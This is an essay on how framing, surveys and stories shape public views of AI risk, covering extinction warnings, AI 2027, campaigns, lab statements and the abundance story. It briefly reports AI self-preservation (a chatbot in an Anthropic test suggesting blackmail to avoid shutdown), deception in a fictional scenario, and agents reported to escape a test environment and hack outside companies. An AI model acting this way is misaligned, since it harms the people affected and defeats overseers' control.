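# How stories and framing shape public understanding of AI risk

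## What frames and narratives are, and how their effects are measured

AI risk covers the harm that artificial intelligence may do, from biased hiring software and lost jobs to human extinction. Most people cannot inspect the technology themselves, so they learn about its dangers from journalists, film-makers, campaigners, politicians and the companies that build it. These sources tell different stories, and four of them take up most of the public argument. Some researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone slows it, stops it or makes it safe (the extinction warning). Many technologists and investors hold that AI will bring health and wealth, so delaying it would do serious harm (the abundance story). Politicians often argue that their country must lead in AI before a rival does, usually China (the race story). Critics, many of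 them academics, hold that talk of all-powerful AI mainly serves the firms that sell it, and that the damage AI already does gets too little attention.

Scholars of communication were studying contests of this kind decades before chatbots existed, and their vocabulary and methods carry over.

### Frames and narratives

Most work on framing starts from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman described framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them more "salient" to the reader, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. One sentence can do all four: "Chatbot companies are endangering children for profit, and Congress should make them pay." Many texts do only one or two. By "salient" Entman meant prominent in the text. Pollsters use "salience" to mean the importance people give an issue compared with other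 issues, which is what the word means from here on.

A narrative is a frame told as a sequence of events, with characters, a cause and an outcome. "AI could escape human control" is a frame. It becomes a narrative when someone tells how a company rushes to train a system it does not understand, the system hides its abilities, and the engineers notice too late. One frame can support many narratives. A narrative can also imply a moral judgment, since the listener works out who the villain is.

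Frames and narratives don't have to move anyone to act. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied social movements in the 1980s, identified three tasks that organisers must complete to turn sympathisers into participants. They must diagnose what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy and a way to achieve it (which Snow and Benford called prognostic framing), and give people a reason to take part themselves instead of leaving it to others. A campaigner against advanced AI might blame companies for racing one another, propose a treaty to halt the race, and tell the audience that legislators count phone calls. Without the last part, the audience may agree with the campaigner but do nothing.

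### One survey result, four messages

The best-known number in the debate comes from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. A random 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity, or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers, which hardly affect the median.

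A writer could report this result as "5% die" or "95% survive." The first is short and alarming, but readers may think it means that one person in twenty will die, when the researchers were estimating the chance of a single outcome for everybody. The second draws attention to the likelier outcome and makes the danger seem secondary. Political scientists call this equivalence framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. In the classic demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when the same option was described as 400 people dying.

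"95% survive" is not quite equivalent here, because the 5% also covers futures in which people are alive but have permanently lost control of their fate. The researchers' implied chance of survival is therefore higher than 95%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, since many respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind.

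A writer who says "one in six" instead of "5%" is reporting the mean rather than the median. This is emphasis framing, in which the communicator chooses different facts to put forward, not just different words. Both statistics are correct, but the mean gives more weight to the most worried researchers. "One in six" also brings Russian roulette to mind, which "5%" does not.

The last version has no number. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, lists the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. A reader who would dispute any percentage can accept this comparison. It also suggests that governments should manage the risk, as they are supposed to do with pandemics and nuclear weapons.

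These are guesses about how readers respond, but there is good evidence that the form of a number matters. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen an effect this large only once. Even a much smaller effect would be a reason not to rely on the exact figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such probabilities hunches with a percent sign attached. Grace and colleagues also write that AI experts show signs of being poor forecasters.

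Journalists covering the same survey led with different findings. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, whose own headline took the critics' side, reported that many headlines in January 2024 gave the 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. VentureBeat led with a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within about 20 years. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* led with the disagreement. Journalists could just as accurately have led with the roughly 68% of researchers who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, which suits the abundance story, or the 86% who saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in false information such as deepfakes, which suits people who want attention on present harms.

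The figure also predates three years of rapid progress, yet people still quote it in the present tense. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon", and none seem to have appeared since. Newer surveys used different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023 about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have changed, but answers to two differently worded questions cannot establish that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a much higher number for a much smaller disaster. In May and June 2026 the median expert on its panel put a 62%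 chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Because both outcomes can be called "AI catastrophe", a writer using that term could cite either 5% or 62%.

### What fiction supplies

People already have ideas about AI when they hear such a number. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 paper. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear that grows out of it.

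| Hope | The fear it can turn into |
|---|---|
| Immortality: longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose what made them human |
| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines meet every desire | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: power over one's enemies | Uprising: the machines turn that power on their owners |

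They argue that loss of control turns each hope into its corresponding fear. Their list fits the current debate about AI fairly well. The abundance story draws on immortality and ease, the race story on dominance, and the extinction warning on uprising. Job loss fits under obsolescence. Biased software and surveillance have no obvious place on the list, which may be one reason campaigners on these issues have to explain so much from scratch.

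Scholars of the subject tend to think this inheritance does harm. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviewees described the common stories as polarised, with AI shown either as a cure for intractable problems or a kind of magic, or as a takeover by superior machines or a threat to one's own job and safety. They blamed films, news media and large technology companies, which they thought were all competing for attention. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly or household chores. Chubb and colleagues state that they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. The interviewers also asked directly for the "dominant" narratives, which partly explains why everyone assumed there were some. The interviews are therefore good evidence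 that experts share a complaint, but finding out whether films actually polarise the public takes other methods.

### What each method can show

To learn which stories are in circulation, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect texts, write a list of categories, and count how many texts fall into each. The counts can show that one frame is becoming more common, or that newspapers prefer it to another, but not whether it influenced any reader. They also depend on how the researchers define the categories. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London applied content analysis to survey answers. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 written replies by hand. Existential risk came to about 3%. But "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and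 "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories, and a coder who merged all four could have reported anything up to about 10%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the codes. Even at 10%, extinction would be well short of a dominant worry, so the main finding holds, though less strongly than "only 3%" suggests.

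Survey experiments test cause and effect by showing randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the text. Grace and colleagues included such an experiment in their survey. They asked 1,321 researchers to judge the risk of extinction from "future AI advances", and another 661 to judge the risk of extinction from human inability to control future advanced AI systems. Loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. Yet the second group gave higher estimates, with a median of 10% instead of 5% and a mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2%. The same gap had appeared in 2022. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, which is roughly what one would expect from Entman's account of framing.

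The weakness of survey experiments is that they don't resemble ordinary life. Participants read the whole text because someone is paying them to, and no opponent answers it. They usually give their opinion minutes later, and any effect may be gone in a week.

Before-and-after surveys resemble experiments but lack a randomly assigned comparison group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the extinction question to an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, a leading advocate of the extinction warning. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These people had chosen to attend, and their initial average was already about three times the researchers' mean, although they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some may have adjusted their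 answers to suit the occasion, and without a comparison group that heard a different talk, we can't separate the effect of the argument from other effects of the event.

Campaign consultants rely on two quicker tools. In forced-choice message ranking, people see messages in pairs or small sets and pick the one they find most convincing. With enough picks, the consultant can rank dozens of messages. But the ranking is only relative, so the top message may still persuade nobody, and people are not especially good at predicting what would change their own minds. In a dial test, viewers turn a knob up or down to show how much they like a speech or advertisement from second to second, so the consultant can see which sentence made approval drop. A frightening passage may score badly and still be the part people remember.

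Opinion polls measure what a population says at one moment, and a series of them with identical wording can track change, but the results depend heavily on that wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 55% chose slowing or stopping. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered the options of slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them. The added condition makes a halt sound temporary and reasonable, which probably explains a good part of the gap. The pollsters also used different samples, so measuring the effect of the wording would require an experiment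 with both versions in one poll.

### Noticing, believing, ranking and acting

Much confusion about AI messages comes from assuming that an effect at one of these stages implies an effect at the next. A person may notice a warning without believing it, believe it but consider it less important than the price of food, or consider it very important and still do nothing about it.

The two researcher surveys measured different stages, which is why their results appear to conflict. AI Impacts measured belief by asking for a probability, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured something closer to salience by asking for the single greatest worry. A researcher can consistently put the probability of extinction at 5% and worry most about fraud.

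Each side has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American that he declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median. That is a strong reply to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but it does not address the objection to asking for probabilities. Most people invited to either survey did not answer, though AI Impacts points out that its response rate was 15%, against 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues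 put the London rate at 7.6% because they count every questionnaire that someone started, while the 4% figure counts only the 4,260 that entered the analysis.

People can believe AI is dangerous yet do little about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Perhaps many respondents did not mean their answer about AI destroying humanity very seriously. It is easy to tell a pollster "somewhat likely", or to agree that preventing extinction should be "a global priority", when nobody asks which other priority should give way. Asking people to choose among issues is a better test of salience. To measure action, researchers have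 to count things people did, such as calling a legislator, giving money or changing a vote, and few studies of AI messages do this.

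## The warning that AI could end humanity

Most people who warn the public about extinction do so because they think it may happen. They argue that people have a right to know if companies are close to building something that could kill everyone, and that anyone who fears this but talks only about biased software or lost jobs is misleading the audience. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and later founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, recalls telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." They wanted to hear more, but jargon such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) meant nothing to them.

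Campaigners also have a political reason for warning the public. For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction seriously. Many sympathetic people found jobs in think tanks, universities, government and the AI companies, but the companies kept developing AI. Some campaigners concluded that officials won't restrain such rich companies until voters pressure them to, and that voters must first hear the warning. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public".

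People who warn that AI could end humanity add that many of those who know the technology best share the fear, which is partly true. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher can agree with that and still give the AI Impacts survey's median answer of 5%, because a 5% chance with no stated date is not an imminent danger. Expert opinion is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it gives little support for telling people that it is likely or near.

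### The one-sentence statement

People who appeal to experts to support this warning rely largely on the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but Meta's leaders had not signed.

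The sentence barely performs Snow and Benford's three tasks. Its diagnosis identifies a risk but no cause or culprit. Its remedy, "mitigating" the risk, could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban, and it gives readers nothing to do. But the organisers had a narrower aim. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might "open up discussion". The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without looking like cranks. Chief executives would have been very unlikely to sign a sentence that blamed their own companies, and without their signatures the statement would probably have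 got much less attention.

A signature on the statement shows little about what the signatory believes, because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 95% could both sign. Exaggeration of the statement began the same day, when the press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had made a weaker claim, which compared how much priority the risks should get. The release also called it crucial to deal with harm that AI was already doing, but the sentence people signed did not mention this.

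### What the nuclear comparison does

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He treats the pandemic as a lesson in preparing for a danger before most people have noticed it. The comparison to nuclear war adds a familiar fear and suggests a remedy, since governments have negotiated nuclear treaties and sent inspectors. It also gives scientists a role, as Hendrycks wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that physicists were having before the atomic bomb existed.

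Many people object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the main objections. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while businesses of every kind use AI. Software is harder to detect than a missile, private firms do much of the AI research, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that writers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and cite old proposals to show that governments have considered radical measures before.

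One of those proposals is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one study in the review, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a treaty on AI, because great powers discussed giving up a decisive weapon and then didn't do it. Hatz studied scholars and policy writers, so her review cannot show what ordinary readers take from the comparison. Some may see it as a case for racing rather than cooperating, because America won the race to build the bomb with the Manhattan Project.

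### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations studying the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a machine far more capable than people would pursue its own goals and have no reason to keep humanity alive. They think this would happen whoever built it, even a careful company or a democratic country.

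The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, though readers often take it for a prophecy. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build superhuman AI, but it treats the outcome as nearly certain if someone does. The word "anyone" rules out the hope every company in the race relies on, that the right people will get there first. It follows that nobody may build it. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would count only an effective treaty shutting AI down as success, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

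*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train any AI system. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. They would also ban research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, but would allow existing safe uses of AI to continue.

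Unlike the 2023 statement, the book comes with a call to action. Visitors to its website read that it is "not too late to change course," and people have pledged there to march on Washington if 100,000 sign up. A conditional pledge makes sense for a frightening message because it addresses the objection that one person's effort is pointless. But a reader who accepts that only a worldwide treaty would be enough may decide the cause is hopeless.

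### A scenario with dates

Few people can picture a superintelligence, but *AI 2027* describes one in a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it online in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and China steals one of its models, which tightens the race. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest AI is working against them. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If OpenBrain races on, AI comes to run the economy and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down for a few months, people keep control, though *AI 2027* concedes that this takes some luck.

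AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives a detailed diagnosis of the danger. In its account, companies and countries are afraid of falling behind, and they train AI to produce work that looks good, which is not the same as making it honest. Yet *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and asks readers only to debate it and write better scenarios, for which the group offered prizes. The group added a remedy in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), which also reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

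Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a scenario because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland also acknowledged that every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. He recalled that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AIs adopt. Readers may well find the story more likely because of its detail, since naming a single cause raised the researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts survey, and *AI 2027* describes a long series of causes.

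The date in AI 2027 caused the most trouble. The scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match the best human experts, but their median estimates, the years by which they thought the odds were even, were later. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct them. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and had moved to about 2030 by the time of Lifland's interview, when Lifland's own was around 2035. A specific date creates urgency and lets anyone check the forecast, unlike a vague warning. But if 2027 passes without AI reaching that level, critics will call the authors wrong about everything, although at publication they already thought a later date more likely than not.

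Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the text both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win converts. Each reading needs a different test, because a story can persuade people even if its predicted dates are wrong.

### The insider and the number

The employee who leaks the memo resembles the lead author, Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and exposed a contract clause that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Real insiders now regularly appear in the extinction warning. The most recent is Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. People who cannot inspect the technology can at least judge a witness, and giving up a well-paid job to speak is some evidence of sincerity. But insiders know how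 a company behaves now, which gives them much less of an advantage in predicting what a machine that does not yet exist would do. The public also hears from an unrepresentative group, because employees who think the risk acceptable have little reason to announce that they are staying.

Insiders often give their fear as a single number, called "p(doom)" in the field, for the probability of doom. One insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Such a figure is short and makes people easy to compare, but it can hide large disagreements over what counts as doom. Lifland thinks that if AI with goals opposed to ours took over, it would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Someone who puts the chance of such a takeover at 40%, and the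 chance that extinction follows at one half, can truthfully answer 20% if doom means extinction, or 40% if it means permanent loss of control.

### Paying for an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make with it received 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Other groups have also funded creators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, has funded 30 projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

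Sponsors reach an audience that already trusts the creator, who may not share the sponsors' view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the worry seriously. Some sponsored videos never mention extinction and deal instead with existing AI systems that behave unexpectedly. The view counts are evidence only of reach, because a view means just that somebody started watching.

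Competition for viewers also affects the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI dangers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. One video is weak evidence, since other things may have helped it, but a creator who sees this has a strong reason to pick the most alarming true detail next time. Viewers who see only the title will not learn that the events took place in a test.

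### Disagreements among the campaigners

Some people who fear extinction don't think campaigners should start with it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. One response is to talk about jobs, as does Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who mostly covers AI through work and whose TikTok audience is about 70% women. Nearer concerns also attract allies. The Future of Life Institute got Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders to endorse a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge".

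The opposite response is that a campaign has to change the low ranking. Allies who joined over jobs might be satisfied with a law that protects jobs but lets companies keep building superintelligence. A campaigner who privately fears extinction but talks about jobs would also be doing what the blunt speakers consider dishonest. That objection does not apply to people like Oganah if their real worry is jobs.

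People who warn about AI also disagree about how certain to sound, as Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares. "Incrementalists" prefer a moderate tone to keep academics, companies and officials willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case without hedging. Alexander observed that each side states its honest opinion and also, "coincidentally", considers that opinion the better publicity, which is a reason to distrust both.

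Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the moderate side in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He argued that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme action without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" and so narrowing the choice of remedies. Kokotajlo similarly worries that parts of his own movement are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much.

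### What the laboratories took up in 2026

Amodei had also argued in January that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on. On 4 June his company, Anthropic, became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, one of them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

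Later that month, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though not for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to brake if necessary. The employees argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. That explains why executives, including Amodei, could sign the request, much as they had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023.

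Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. A more capable swarm, he feared, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

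- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

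None of this would halt training. Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense", because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. He attributes his change of mind to new capabilities and an accident, and does not credit the campaigners.

OpenAI's leaders came closest to the campaigners' language on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather have no superintelligence than one whose creation "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring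 progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. They did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

Critics suspect that such warnings are partly marketing. Even if the warnings are sincere, the proposals share much of the campaigners' account of the danger but include little of what they want done about it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to forbid.

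## The promise of abundance and the cost of delay

Building smarter AI is "imperative" only if stopping would also do harm, and people who tell the abundance story think it would do a great deal. Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, and hundreds of millions live in extreme poverty. If AI could bring cures and economic growth sooner, some people would die because of a delay. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients a drug that doesn't exist would have saved.

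### How AI is supposed to do it

Amodei, an executive better known for his warnings, gives the fullest account of the abundance AI could bring in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's argument about medicine starts from the claim that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, because they give scientists new ways to measure or alter living things. Scientists could often have made these discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that biology is short of talented researchers, and that AI could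 supply them. He guesses that discoveries would then come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could happen in one year, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

The results he expects include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and lifespans of about 150 years. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Ten years is more plausible than five, because 20% growth from the $2,000 he gives for the region leads to about $5,000 per person after five years and $12,000 after ten, or less if the population grows.

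Amodei calls all of this guesswork, and he is less sure about economics than about biology. The weakest step in his argument about biology is probably the inference that discoveries came late because talent was scarce. Biologists in the 1990s had thousands of curiosities to follow up besides CRISPR, and most led nowhere, so CRISPR looks like the obvious choice only in hindsight. A cleverer researcher might have picked it sooner, or might still have needed to try many of the others first.

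Sam Altman tells the story with much less argument. In early 2025 he forecast on his blog that in a decade perhaps everyone on earth would be able to accomplish more than the most influential person can today. PC Gamer found the claim surprising enough to put in a headline. That June, he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read the essay, and sums up its thesis as "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, because Altman also wrote that researchers must solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people want it to, though his tone is soothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite. Even Faster,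 Please!, a newsletter that favours fast growth, was wary. Its article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and pointed out that Altman's title makes superintelligence sound manageable, even mundane.

### Caution as the enemy

Amodei describes the risks of AI as "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future, so reducing them is how people get the cures AI promises. He spends more time talking about risks than benefits because he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits whatever he says, while the size of the risks depends on what people do. He also worries that an AI company's praise of AI would sound like propaganda.

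Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the benefits are much more fragile. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that markets pass nearly all its value on to the public, and that cheap intelligence and energy could eventually make every physical good as cheap as a pencil. He says the obstacle is a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The manifesto is a far more complete mobilising frame than the one-sentence statement on extinction, because Andreessen names a culprit (bad ideas, he says, not bad people), offers a remedy, and invites readers to become conquerors on a hero's journey.

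Andreessen's main historical evidence is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country built far fewer. Andreessen blames excessive precaution and calls the failure "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" in his lifetime. The example is strong because countries that turned away from reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. Amodei also uses the example, alongside supersonic flight and elevators, and thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about two months instead of nine. His position shows that someone can believe needless caution kills and still want more caution about AI.

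Other delays saved people. In 1960 and 1961 an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In countries that had approved it, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. A list of needless panics can show that caution sometimes does great harm, but to learn how often caution is mistaken, one would also have to count the cases where it was right.

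### The physics of e/acc

Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Their owners helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), which Beff Jezos introduced in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The story in e/acc's founding text differs from the abundance story, although people often treat e/acc as that story's extreme wing.

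In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it up. In their account, life is one such arrangement, intelligence helps life do this better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever uses them well. They say regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to steer, and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

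Curing diseases and ending poverty are not part of this argument. The post declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Jezos counts himself among the post-humanists, who expect minds to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. That would be little comfort to a parent who wants AI to cure a sick child. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The reply identifies the gap in the argument, which is that even if physics favours an outcome, that gives nobody a reason to want it.

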